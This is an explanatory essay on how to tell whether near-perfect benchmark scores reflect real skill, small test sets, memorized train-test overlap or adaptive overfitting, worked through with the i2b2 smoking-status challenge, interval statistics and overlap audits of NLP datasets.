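# Near-perfect scores on shared-task benchmarks: overfitting or skill, and how to tell

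## Shared tasks, F-scores and the meaning of overfitting

A shared task is a competition in which research teams use the same data to build systems for the same problem, then submit their output for scoring on the same test set. The format is common in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and in machine learning more widely. Each competition ends in a ranking and a table of scores, usually F-scores, which run from 0 to 1. Occasionally a system scores 1.0, or very close to it, in one category. The system may have learnt the task, or the test may have been too small, too easy or too familiar to show whether it did. Sceptics tend to call this "overfitting", but people use that word for at least three different faults, and fixing one does not fix the others.

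### How a shared task runs

The organisers collect examples, pay or persuade people to label them with the right answers, and divide them into sets. Teams build their systems on the training set, which includes the answers. They compare versions of their systems on a development set, which the organisers supply or the teams set aside from the training data, so that the comparison uses examples the systems were not trained on. The answers to the test set stay hidden. Traditionally, the organisers release only the test inputs for a short evaluation period, the teams send back their systems' outputs, and the organisers score them and publish a leaderboard, which ranks the systems by test score. Online platforms often extend the evaluation period to several weeks and update the leaderboard while teams are still submitting.

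Organisers usually cap the number of submissions, often at three, because each score a team gets back reveals a little about the hidden answers. On the forum for a 2021 task of BioCreative, a series of competitions in biomedical text mining, an organiser told a participant that each team had at most three tries.

A contest should state its scoring rule as clearly as its dates, but some don't. A contest on predicting people's financial health in several African countries opened on 12 December 2025 with a closing date, a date for revealing the results, and "F1 score" as its metric. Two weeks later, when more than 400 people had signed up, Moujoudix (2025), in *Which F1-score ?*, asked the forum whether that meant macro-F1 or weighted F1. The difference matters a good deal, as counts from a real case will show.

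### The i2b2 smoking challenge

In 2006 a US medical-informatics project called i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) ran a shared task on hospital discharge summaries, the reports that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. Systems had to read each summary and assign the patient to one of five smoking categories. *i2b2 First Shared-Task on Natural Language Challenges for Clinical Data*, a poster by the organisers Uzuner, Szolovits and Kohane, defined the categories. A past smoker has not smoked for at least a year. A current smoker has smoked within the past year. "Smoker" is for patients who are either past or current smokers when the record is too vague to tell which. A non-smoker has never smoked. "Unknown" means that the summary does not mention smoking.

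Two lung specialists labelled each record, and a third gave a judgment where they disagreed. Their agreement across 1,000 records was about 0.6 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Uzuner and colleagues took this as a sign that the task is hard even for doctors. But they also left out disputed records unless a majority label emerged, which made the task easier, because a system would stumble on the same records that specialists cannot agree on. Many such records never reached the competitors, so scores from this challenge reflect performance on the clearer cases.

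The final dataset had 502 records, 398 for training and 104 for testing. The test set had 63 unknowns, 16 non-smokers, 11 past smokers, 11 current smokers and 3 in the vague "smokers" category.

One of the simplest and best-documented entries is a system with seven hand-written rules. Wicentowski and Sydes published its full results in 2008 in *Using Implicit Information to Identify Smoking Status in Smoke-Blind Medical Discharge Summaries*. The system goes through a summary clause by clause and stops at the first clause that matches a rule. For example, a negation word before a smoking word gives "non-smoker", and "packs" before a word like "day" or "week" gives "current smoker". If no clause matches, the system outputs "unknown". The table below shows its confusion matrix on the test set, which counts how often records of each true category (rows) received each label (columns), and the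 scores calculated from those counts.

| True category | Current | Past | Smoker | Non-smoker | Unknown | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current (11) | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Past (11) | 3 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Smoker (3) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Non-smoker (16) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
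| Unknown (63) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

So a program that fits on half a page scored a perfect 1.0 on one category and zero on another, in the same run.

### Precision, recall and F1

For any one category, call a record a true positive (TP) if it belongs there and the system put it there, a false positive (FP) if the system put it there wrongly, and a false negative (FN) if it belongs there and the system put it somewhere else. Then

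$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of the system's "non-smoker" labels, say, that are right. Recall is the share of the real non-smokers that it found. The F-score, or F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

The system labelled 17 records "non-smoker" and 15 of them were, so precision for that class is 15/17, or 0.88. There were 16 real non-smokers, so recall is 15/16, or 0.94. F1 is 30/33, or 0.91. One of the two false positives was a summary with "no tobacco" in one clause and a seventeen-year habit of three packs a day in the next. The system stopped at the first clause, but a human reader would see that the patient was a past smoker.

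The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of precision and recall than an ordinary average is, which makes F1 harder to inflate by doing well on only one of them. A system that labeled every record "unknown" would have a recall of 1.0 on that category, but its precision would be 63/104 and its F1 about 0.75. That score still looks respectable, even though the system ignores what the records say, and it comes entirely from how common the category is.

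The F1 for "smoker" is zero because none of the seven rules outputs that label. The system therefore could not have got any of the three records right. Its precision for that label is zero divided by zero, and scorers by convention enter an F1 of 0.

### One matrix, several overall scores

There are two main ways of boiling five F-scores down to one. Micro-averaging, in the recipe on a course slide, the University of Illinois' *Micro-Averaging of Precision and Recall*, means pooling all the decisions first and computing precision and recall afterwards:

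$$\text{micro-}F_1 = \frac{2\sum_k TP_k}{2\sum_k TP_k+\sum_k FP_k+\sum_k FN_k}$$

where $k$ runs over the categories. When every record gets exactly one label, each mistake is a false positive for one category and a false negative for another, so the two error sums are equal and micro-F1 is simply the share of records that the system got right. Here that is 90 out of 104, or 0.865.

Macro-averaging works in the other order. One scores each category separately and then takes the plain mean, as in the companion slide, the University of Illinois' *(Macro) Average Over All the Categories*:

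$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F_{1,k}$$

with $K$ the number of categories. For the seven rules this comes to 0.59. Weighted F1, the other option in Moujoudix's question, also averages the categories' F-scores but counts each in proportion to its number of records, and it gives 0.86. The same 104 outputs therefore deserve either "86%" or "59%", depending on a choice that a contest description may not spell out.

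The gap comes from the three vague smokers, who make up 3% of the records but 20% of the macro-average. If the system had correctly labelled one of the two that it took for current smokers, its macro-F1 would have risen from 0.59 to 0.69, but its micro-F1 only from 0.865 to 0.875. Later researchers have sometimes dropped the category. *Mining Severe Drug Hypersensitivity Reaction Cases in Pediatric Electronic Health Records*, which used the smoking data as a side test, followed earlier work in ignoring it and scored on 101 records. Dropping the category from the matrix above raises macro-F1 to 0.76 without changing any of the system's outputs. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) objects more generally that researchers often pick a "macro" metric without specifying what they expect from it, although the choice can change the ranking in a shared task.

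An average score can also hide differences between categories. Of the 90 records the system classified correctly, 63 were unknowns. Of the 41 records with information about smoking, it classified 27 correctly (66%).

### Why "unknown" came out perfect

The organisers define a record as "unknown" if it does not mention smoking, which can be checked with a short list of words. Before writing any rules, Wicentowski and Sydes looked through the training records and found that explicit mentions of smoking, or their absence, settled every label. The instructions they describe also let annotators use general medical knowledge, but they found no record that required it. The *Dataset Card for n2c2 2006 Smoking Status*, a description of the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, likewise describes the specialists' labels as based strictly on explicitly stated facts.

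An even clearer example is the later system in *Building a tobacco user registry by extracting multiple smoking behaviors* (Palmer, Hassanpour and colleagues, 2019), which searches for a few word stems and passes only the words around them to a trained classifier. It automatically labels any note with none of the stems "unknown", so those notes involve no learning. An earlier version used six stems, but Palmer and colleagues found that four ("smok", "cig", "tobac" and "nicoti") worked as well. Their system, too, scored 1.00 on the 63 unknowns and 0 on the three vague smokers.

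Wicentowski and Sydes also removed the smoking terms from the records by hand and trained a statistical classifier on the remaining text to distinguish smokers of any kind from non-smokers. Its F1 for smokers in the test set was about 0.6. The seven rules had reached 0.94 on the original text with the three smoking categories merged. The missing words may not explain the whole drop, because the method changed too, but three people with medical expertise did about as poorly as the classifier on a sample of the edited training records.

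The perfect score on "unknown" still reflects real skill, though the category requires very little of it. The absence of smoking words is what "unknown" means, so a system that checks for it is doing the task. A giveaway cue, by contrast, is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but is no part of the task, such as a hospital's letterhead that happens to go with one diagnosis.

### Three things called overfitting

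In the textbook sense, a system overfits when it picks up accidents of its training examples and so does better on them than on fresh examples from the same source. The seven rules show a mild case. They got 92.7% of the training records right and 86.5% of the test records. Wicentowski and Sydes warn that the training figure was bound to be high because they wrote the rules while looking at those records. Part of the drop comes from a slightly different mix of categories. If the rules had done as well on each category as they had in training, they would have got about 95 of the 104 test records right instead of 90. Nearly all of that shortfall is among current and past smokers. F1 on "unknown", the category with the perfect score, went from 0.994 in training to 1.000 on the test, which shows no sign of this kind of overfitting. A hidden test set is meant to expose such overfitting, and it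 does so fairly well if the test items are really new to the system.

Adaptive overfitting is a different fault, and a hidden test set only partly protects against it. It occurs when earlier scores on a test set guide later choices, which raises the score on that same test set even if no system has seen the answers. If a team submits ten variants and keeps the one that scored best, some of that variant's lead is luck with those particular records. The i2b2 organisers allowed three entries per team, which left little room for this, but that limit ended with the competition. The listing for Harvard Medical School's *NLP Data Set #1A* now offers the 502 smoking records with training set, test set and answers together, so a researcher can score any number of variants. Palmer and colleagues, working more than a decade after the challenge, guarded against this by tuning their system with cross-validation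 inside the training data, a good practice that nobody enforces.

The same thing can happen to a development set. *Mayo clinic NLP system for patient smoking status identification* (2008) reports an F-score of 0.926 on data the system's builders had held back and 0.856 on the official test. Repeated tuning against the held-back data could produce this gap, but so could chance, since seven points on a test of 104 records is about seven records. The two scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

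The remaining sense of overfitting is dataset-specific fitting, where success depends on features of one dataset and disappears on other data for the same task. A system with this fault can pass a properly run test on hidden, never-reused records, because those records come from the same hospitals as the training records and are written in the same style. Palmer and colleagues describe this as a known limitation of smoking-status systems, which tend to work best on records from the institution where they were trained. To check their own system for it, they trained it a second time on notes from the Dartmouth-Hitchcock health system in New Hampshire and ran it on the i2b2 test set. The overall score fell only slightly, from 0.90 with i2b2 training to 0.88, and the score for "unknown" stayed at 1.00.

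The system recognised 24 of the 25 patients with any smoking history as smokers of some kind when trained on i2b2 data, but only 20 when trained on Dartmouth data. For a hospital that wants to find smokers and offer them help, this increase from one missed patient to five matters most, but the 63 easy records nearly hid it in the average.

The easy category, "unknown", was also harder on Dartmouth's notes. After training on Dartmouth data, the system had an F1 of 0.95 for "unknown" on Dartmouth's test notes, and it mislabeled about nine of the 108 notes in that category. Each of those nine must have contained one of the stems, since the system labels every other note "unknown" by default. Perhaps they mentioned a relative's smoking or a smoke alarm. Palmer and colleagues had picked half of their notes because they contained "smok", so their sample probably had more of these misleading mentions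 than ordinary notes would.

### Four readings of a near-perfect score

A score at or near 1.0 on a shared task can have several explanations. The test set may be so small that even a perfect score leaves a wide confidence interval around the true error rate. The system may have memorized the data, because items or parts of items occur in both the training and the test set. Developers may have fitted the system to the test set through repeated submissions, using each round of scores to guide their next choices. Or the skill may be real, and the system would do as well on new cases of the same task.

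## The view that a tiny test set makes perfect scores uninformative

The simplest objection to a perfect score is that it may rest on very few items. The smoking challenge had three test records in its smallest category and 63 in its largest. A 1.0 would look the same in the results table for either category, but how much skill it implies depends heavily on the number of records.

### What a perfect score rules out

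Suppose a system has a true recall of $p$ in some category, meaning that it would find a fraction $p$ of an unlimited supply of that category's records. If the test set contains $n$ records drawn independently from that supply, the chance that the system finds all of them is $p^n$. With three records, a system with a true recall of 0.9 finds them all 73% of the time, and a system with a true recall of 0.5 does so 12.5% of the time.

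The Clopper–Pearson interval, which statisticians call "exact", turns this calculation round. Its lower limit is the true recall at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would turn up only 2.5% of the time. (A 95% interval allows 2.5% for each end.) No result is better than $n$ out of $n$, so the lower limit $p_L$ satisfies

$$p_L^{\,n} = 0.025, \qquad p_L = 0.025^{1/n}$$

and the upper limit is 1. Over many repeated tests, intervals built this way contain the true recall at least 95% of the time. The table gives the limit for the category sizes in the smoking test, next to the limit from the Wilson interval, an approximate method that comes up again below.

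| Items, all correct | Exact lower limit | Wilson lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 11 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 63 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same result without a calculator. If a system makes no errors on $n$ items, its true error rate is probably below $3/n$. The 3 comes from setting the chance of no errors, $(1-e)^n$, equal to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for a small error rate $e$ the logarithm of $1-e$ is about $-e$, so $e \approx 3/n$. The rule puts the whole 5% on one side, so it gives a slightly lower limit than the table, where the corresponding number is 3.7. For 63 items the limit is 4.8%, and for three items it is 100%, which is uninformative.

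The same formula gives the test size needed to reach a chosen lower limit. A system must answer 72 questions without a mistake to raise the exact lower limit to 0.95, and 368 to raise it to 0.99. Many tests, and most single categories within tests, are smaller than that. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, list several from the evaluation of language models, the systems behind chatbots. AIME, a US school mathematics competition also used as a benchmark, has 15 problems, so a perfect score gives a lower limit of 0.78. FrontierMath has around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Bowyer and colleagues argue that a large total does not make up for small categories, because problems from different sub-tasks are not draws from one common pool, so each sub-task needs its own interval.

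"Uninformative" is too strong, even for a test of 11 records. A system with a true recall of 0.99 gets all 11 right about 90% of the time, while one that guesses by coin toss does so once in 2,048 attempts, so a perfect score almost rules out guessing. But it can't separate a very good system from a fairly good one, since a system with a true recall of 0.9 also gets a perfect score 31% of the time. A test of 63 records separates these two much better, because the system at 0.99 gets a perfect score 53% of the time and the one at 0.9 only about 0.1%. Whether a test is too small therefore depends on which systems the reader wants to tell apart.

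### Error bars that vanish

Most published error bars come from a different formula, which relies on the central limit theorem: the average of many independent results follows a bell curve, whatever the results themselves look like. For a share $\hat p$ of correct answers out of $n$, the standard error and the 95% interval are

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}, \qquad \hat p \pm 1.96 \times SE$$

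*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this approach for language models, and recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error beside every score. This would improve most leaderboards. But at a perfect score $1-\hat p$ is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, even if the test has only three questions.

On a real 20-question test of how well models use software tools, Bowyer and colleagues show that some intervals shrink to a single point and others run past the ends of the scale. They also simulated 80,000 small tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and known true accuracies. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The intervals fail much more often for a good system on a small category. A system with a true recall of 0.9 scores 11 out of 11 in 31% of tests,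 and the formula's interval then always excludes 0.9, so its "95%" interval is wrong at least 31% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than the papers' titles suggest. They accept the formula for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and most of Miller's examples are that large. For small tests they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider the exact interval too wide. They are right on average, but I don't think the extra width is wasted when a score is suspiciously perfect. A system with a true recall of 0.43 gets three out of three 8% of the time, and the Wilson interval wrongly excludes 0.43 each time.

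### Many categories and many systems

Readers of a results table tend to look for a 1.0, and the more categories they check, the more likely they are to find one that arose by chance. If a system with a true recall of 0.9 in every category took a test with the smoking challenge's category sizes, it would have a 90% chance of getting every record right in at least one of the five categories. Without the three-record category, the chance would still be 62%.

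More systems make a lucky score likelier again. Eighteen teams had committed to the smoking challenge when Uzuner and colleagues wrote their poster, and each could send in three entries, so 23 runs is a realistic number for a task of this kind. If each run has a true recall of 0.9 and the runs err independently, the chance that at least one of them is perfect is

$$1-(1-0.9^{\,n})^{23}$$

| Items in the category | One run perfect | At least one of 23, independent errors | At least one of 23, some shared errors |
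|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 11 | 31% | over 99.9% | 57% |
| 16 | 19% | 99% | 44% |
| 63 | 0.1% | 3% | 2% |

Weak systems benefit too. Among 23 independent coin-tossers, the chance that at least one gets three out of three is 95%.

The last column is closer to real competitions, because systems tend to fail on the same records. Miller expects scores on individual questions to be correlated even between unrelated models, because questions that are hard for one model are often hard for another. The column assumes that every system fails on the same 5% of records and gets about 94.7% of the others right, which keeps each system's overall recall at 0.9. If the test includes one of the impossible records, no run can be perfect, however many teams take part. A category of 11 records contains none of them 57% of the time, so the chance of a perfect run cannot exceed 57%. If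 all 23 systems were identical, the chance would be 31%, the same as for one system.

The three vague "smoker" records are an example of this. The seven hand-written rules failed on them, and so did the system from Palmer and colleagues, even after it had trained on Dartmouth's notes instead.

When systems share errors, a lucky 1.0 is rarer, but several perfect scores are also weaker evidence of skill. If the 11 records include no impossible one, about 55% of the runs will be perfect together, and their agreement will look like confirmation. All three entries from Wicentowski and Sydes scored 63 out of 63 on "unknown", although two used a classifier trained only to tell smokers from non-smokers. Presumably the same keyword search picked out the "unknown" records for all three, in which case their perfect scores should be counted as one result.

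A reader who has picked the best of 23 runs can correct for that selection by dividing the 2.5% in the exact formula by 23, which is called the Bonferroni correction. The lower limit for 11 out of 11 then falls from 0.72 to 0.54, and the limit for 63 out of 63 falls from 0.94 to 0.90. The correction is valid whether or not the runs share errors, though it is stricter than necessary when they do.

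Small categories are equally unreliable for separating first place from second. Miller recommends comparing two systems question by question, since only the questions on which they differ provide evidence that one is better. If one system gets 11 out of 11 and its rival gets nine, they differ on two records. When two equally good systems differ on two records, the same system is right on both half the time. The difference would pass the usual 5% significance threshold only if the rival missed at least six of the 11.

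### An interval for F1

The limits so far apply to recall, and also to precision if $n$ is the number of times the system used the label. They do not apply to F1, because F1 is not a share of a fixed set of records. It counts each true positive twice, and its denominator changes with the system's mistakes. If a system's only error is missing one of 11 records, its recall falls to 0.91 but its F1 falls only to 0.95.

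Researchers often use the bootstrap for such scores. They draw a new test set of the same size at random from the old one, with repeats, calculate the score, and do this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives the interval. But if the system made no mistakes in a category, the new test sets contain none in that category either. Every F1 is then 1.0, as long as the category appears at all, and the interval again has no width. The method does better when the system made some errors, but in simulations of F1, Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals still contained the true value less often than they should.

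A Bayesian interval avoids the collapse because it does not start from the test alone. It starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each level of skill was beforehand, updates it with the counts, and reports the range that holds 95% of the resulting probability. Idiap's *Source code for credible.bayesian.utils* (2023), from a Swiss research institute, implements a method for F1 that dates from 2005. The program draws two random numbers many times over,

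$$U \sim \text{Gamma}(TP+\lambda,\ \text{scale } 2), \qquad V \sim \text{Gamma}(FP+FN+2\lambda,\ \text{scale } 1)$$

and calculates $F_1 = U/(U+V)$ for each pair. The gamma distribution is a family of curves for positive quantities, and $\lambda$ sets the prior. With no errors at all, $FP+FN$ is zero, but the $2\lambda$ remains and keeps $V$ above zero. The prior acts as a small allowance for mistakes that the test was too short to reveal.

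With a flat prior ($\lambda = 1$), the lower limit for a perfect F1 is 0.44 with three items, 0.78 with 11, 0.84 with 16 and 0.96 with 63. Bowyer and colleagues propose a flat prior over the four cells of true and false positives and negatives, which gives the same distribution. These limits are higher than those for recall, partly because each error lowers F1 less than it lowers recall.

The choice of prior matters most when there are few test items. Idiap suggests $\lambda = 0.5$ to users who are unsure, a prior that gives more weight to very high and very low skill. It raises the limit from 0.44 to 0.52 for three items, but only from 0.96 to 0.97 for 63. According to the documentation, intervals from the simpler version for precision and recall contain the true value less often than intended near 0 and 1, where perfect scores fall, but still more than 85% of the time.

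### Several items from one document

All these calculations treat the items as independent. This is nearly true of the smoking records, which contain one discharge summary for each of 502 patients. But the i2b2 organisers also ran a task in which systems had to find names, dates and other identifying details in clinical records, and a single summary can contain many of those. Uzuner and colleagues replaced each real name with an invented one, which they tried to use consistently throughout a record. A system that recognises a patient's name once has a good chance of recognising it again, so ten mentions of that name provide less evidence than ten independent items.

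Miller measured the effect on three language-model benchmarks using standard errors that allow for such groups. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the error bar became three times as wide. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of items, the questions carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, the error bar nearly doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it grew by only a tenth.

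Like the ordinary standard error, this correction fails at a perfect score, because it works by checking whether mistakes clump together and there are none. A cautious reader can count documents instead. If 63 correct answers come from seven letters, the system handled all seven letters without a mistake, which gives an exact lower limit of 0.59, compared with 0.94 when counting answers. Bowyer and colleagues also tested Miller's correction on small simulated tests and found its intervals too narrow. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model with a separate difficulty for each group produced intervals that contained the true value as often as intended at every test size.

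### Wrong labels and annotator agreement

A perfect score can also be suspicious if some of the reference labels are wrong. If 5% of them are, a system that always gives the true answer will score about 95%. To score higher, a system has to reproduce some of the annotators' mistakes. It can learn consistent mistakes from the training labels, such as counting everyone who "smokes socially" as a past smoker. It can't learn random mistakes this way, so a system that reproduces several of them has probably seen the test labels.

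A small category may contain no wrong labels to reproduce. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all labels are correct is 57% for a category of 11 records but only 4% for one of 63. A score of 1.0 on a large category is therefore suspicious if its labels are known to be noisy.

People often estimate the noise from how well the annotators agreed. Alzubi, Alzoubi and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Detection of Substance-Use Status and Related Information from Clinical Text*, who reused the smoking records, give a kappa of 0.84 for the doctors who labelled them. The organisers' lower figure of 0.6 included the disputed records, which may explain the difference. It is tempting to conclude that no honest system can score above 0.84, but kappa is not on the same scale as accuracy. It is

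$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of records on which two annotators agree and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If both doctors used the five labels in the proportions of the test set, chance agreement would be about 0.41. A kappa of 0.84 then corresponds to agreement on 91% of the records.

A system can score above 91% without overfitting. Two doctors who are each right 95% of the time, and who err independently, agree on only about 90% of records. The final labels can be better than either doctor's because a third doctor judged the records on which the two disagreed, and a system that learns from those labels can match them more closely than a single specialist does. The overall figure also doesn't show where the doctors disagreed. They are much more likely to differ over whether a patient is a current or a past smoker than over whether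 a summary mentions smoking at all. A perfect F1 on "unknown" is therefore no sign of leaked answers, but a perfect F1 on all five categories would deserve a closer look.

### What the interval leaves out

The small-test objection is weak for the smoking challenge's best-known perfect score. That 1.0 was for the largest category, "unknown", and its lower confidence limit is 0.94. The system's seven rules had found 250 of the 252 "unknown" records in the training data, or about 99%. A system with that accuracy would get all 63 test records right about 61% of the time, so the perfect score is unsurprising.

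The restriction to "such records" is important because Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, and the interval describes performance on that population only. The system from Palmer and colleagues was perfect on the i2b2 "unknown" records but missed nine at Dartmouth. If the two collections were equally hard for it, all nine misses would fall among the Dartmouth notes only about 1.4% of the time. Sampling error is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, and a wider interval around the i2b2 score would not have been the right remedy.

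The formula also doesn't account for how the system got its answers. A system that scores 10,000 out of 10,000 has an exact lower limit of 0.9996, even if it memorised all the answers beforehand. A larger test set reduces the doubt about luck, but not the doubt about whether the system had already seen the items.

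## The view that systems remember the data instead of learning the task

A system can answer a test item correctly because it has learned a rule that covers the item, or because it has stored a nearly identical item with its label. Sceptics suspect storage because organisers usually make the training and test sets by splitting a single collection, and most collections contain near-duplicates.

### How the same material lands on both sides

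Organizers usually split a collection into training and test sets at random. This makes the two sets similar, which seems fair to the competitors, but it can also put near-copies of training items in the test set. If 80% of the items go into training and a test item has one near-copy in the collection, there is an 80% chance that the copy is in the training set. If the test item has nine related items, such as other sentences from the same article, at least one of them is almost certainly in the training set.

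AIMed, a dataset about interactions between proteins, is an example. Each item is a sentence with two proteins marked, and the system must decide whether the sentence says they interact. A sentence that names three proteins becomes three items with the same wording, and a random split can put one in the test set and two in training. Elangovan, He and Verspoor compared random splits with splits that kept all items from the same document together in *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021). Three systems had F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.78 on the random splits, and each lost 0.13 or 0.14 when the documents stayed together. The systems saw placeholders instead of protein names, so they can't have been remembering the names, and it was the familiar sentences that helped them.

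Templates and authors also repeat across training and test sets. Elangovan and colleagues cite work on emrQA, a set of questions about medical records, in which models did significantly worse when questions built on the same template could not appear in both sets. Similarly, if one doctor always writes "neg tob" for non-smokers, a system trained on one example of the phrase will label that doctor's other non-smokers correctly, though doctors at another hospital may never use it. The smoking challenge had one summary per patient, which rules out repeated patients but not repeated doctors.

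### Giveaway cues are a different fault

A system can pick the right label from a giveaway cue, even in a sentence unlike any in its training set. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Crowdworkers wrote many of the second sentences, and when they had to produce a contradiction, they often just added a negation. A word like "not" was therefore enough to predict the label. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) recount in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that some models did surprisingly well on several such datasets without seeing the first sentence.

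Deleting duplicates therefore doesn't remove cues to the answer. A test set can share no item, name or template with the training data and still be full of cues, because the same crowdworkers wrote both. Researchers look for repeats by comparing the two sets, and for cues by hiding part of the input.

### How an overlap audit works

An overlap audit finds the nearest training item to each test item. Elangovan and colleagues turn every text into a list of word counts, leave out very common words, and calculate

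$$s(t)=\max_{r\,\in\,\text{training set}}\ \frac{t\cdot r}{\lVert t\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

where $t$ and $r$ are the word counts of a test item and a training item. The fraction, called cosine similarity, is 0 if two texts share no words and 1 if they have the same words in the same proportions. The auditor then sorts the test items into bands by $s$ and scores each band separately. If a system relies on memory, its score should be lower in the bands that are less like the training data.

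Word counts are a crude measure of similarity. In SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative, "it's still not a good movie" is a perfect match for "good movie", because "not" is one of the words excluded from the count. A system that copied the label of this nearest neighbour would be wrong. The measure can also miss paraphrases that use different words.

An auditor also has to know what a given similarity score means for the task. *LARK* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, uses Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct elements two texts share divided by the number of distinct elements across the two. A maths problem with all its numbers changed typically scores 0.7 to 0.95 against the original, and an unrelated problem on the same topic scores below 0.2. None of the 30 problems in AIME-2024 reached 0.4 against any of the 5,000 problems in the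 training pool. The pool therefore looks clean, but the underlying model may already have been trained on the test problems.

### Shared-task data under audit

Elangovan and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT on three shared-task datasets and scored it separately on test examples grouped into bands by their similarity to the training data. BERT had to find gene names in biomedical sentences for BC2GM, chemical names in patents for ChEMU, and articles about protein interactions for BC3ACT. The table gives the F1 score for each band, with the band's share of the test set in brackets.

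| Similarity to nearest training item | BC2GM | ChEMU | BC3ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 0.745 (20%) | none | 0.564 (47%) |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.824 (74%) | 0.856 (10%) | 0.599 (51%) |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.871 (5%) | 0.937 (60%) | 0.630 (2%) |
| 0.75 and above | 0.785 (1%) | 0.967 (30%) | none |
| Whole test set | 0.817 | 0.941 | 0.587 |

ChEMU matters most here because its scores are close to perfect. In its test set, 90% of the material is at least 50% similar to something in the training set, and F1 on the remaining 10% is 0.856. The headline F1 of 0.941 therefore overstates performance on less familiar patents by 8.5 points.

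The top similarity band of BC2GM does not fit the pattern, but it contains only 47 of 5,000 sentences, many of them fragments such as "Copyright 1999 Academic Press". Six sentences with exact copies in the training set account for the drop in recall. Elangovan and colleagues infer that the model had not learned even the training copies, but inconsistent labels between the test sentences and their copies would have the same effect. When the test set is split by similarity into four groups of equal size, F1 rises steadily from 0.754 in the least similar group to 0.859 in the most similar.

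The evidence from the other datasets is weaker. On BC3ACT, accuracy falls from 85.8% to 77.5% as F1 rises, possibly because the mix of categories changes from band to band. On SST2, accuracy rises from 85.0% in the bottom band to 96.8% in the top one, but the bottom figure reflects about three errors in 20 sentences. Splitting the data into four equal groups gives nearly flat accuracies of 92.8%, 93.2%, 94.1% and 92.9%. Small samples can make an audit unreliable too, and some of the smallest SST2 bands have an F1 of 1.0.

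### Questions with a twin in the training set

Identifying paraphrased questions requires human judges. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) examined three sets of factual questions whose official splits were random. None contained exact duplicates. For 1,000 test questions from each set, annotators read up to 50 training questions with similar answers and marked any that asked the same thing. They found a match for between 27.5% and 33.6% of the test questions. Most pairs differed by only a word or two, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". For 58% to 72% of the test questions, the answer appeared somewhere in the training set.

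Lewis and colleagues then scored existing systems on each group. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries.

| System | Twin question in training | Only the answer in training | Neither | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID, which looks up Wikipedia passages | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 51.4 |
| T5-11B, a large model without look-up | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 | 36.6 |
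| BART, a smaller model without look-up | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 26.5 |
| Nearest training question, answer copied | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 26.7 |

The last row shows a program that finds the most similar training question and returns its answer. It can't produce an answer missing from the training set, yet it slightly outscored BART. On WebQuestions, another of the sets, BART fell from 71.5% on questions with a twin to 1.6% when neither question nor answer had occurred in training. (Declerck and colleagues quote the first figure as 76%, but the original table has 71.5%.) Questions with a twin made up 27.5% of the WebQuestions sample, so they must have accounted for roughly 70% of BART's correct answers.

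Part of the fall has a cause other than memory. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries, are rarer among the questions with no overlap, which makes those questions harder for all systems. Even FID, which can look things up, loses half its score on them. But three other systems correctly answered 21% to 22% of the no-overlap questions in WebQuestions, compared with 1.6% for BART, so a system could answer many more of them than BART did.

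### A system that recited facts

A clear example comes from split-and-rephrase, a task in which a system rewrites one long sentence as several short ones with the same meaning. The dataset has over a million examples, but they are built from only 5,544 distinct long sentences and 9,552 distinct short ones. Aharoni and Goldberg (2018), in *Split and Rephrase*, trained a standard neural network on it that scored 77.5 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many word sequences an output shares with reference answers. The best earlier system that worked from the text alone scored 48.9. When they read the outputs, they found that 1,645 of 1,693 sentences (97%) appeared word for word in the training set.

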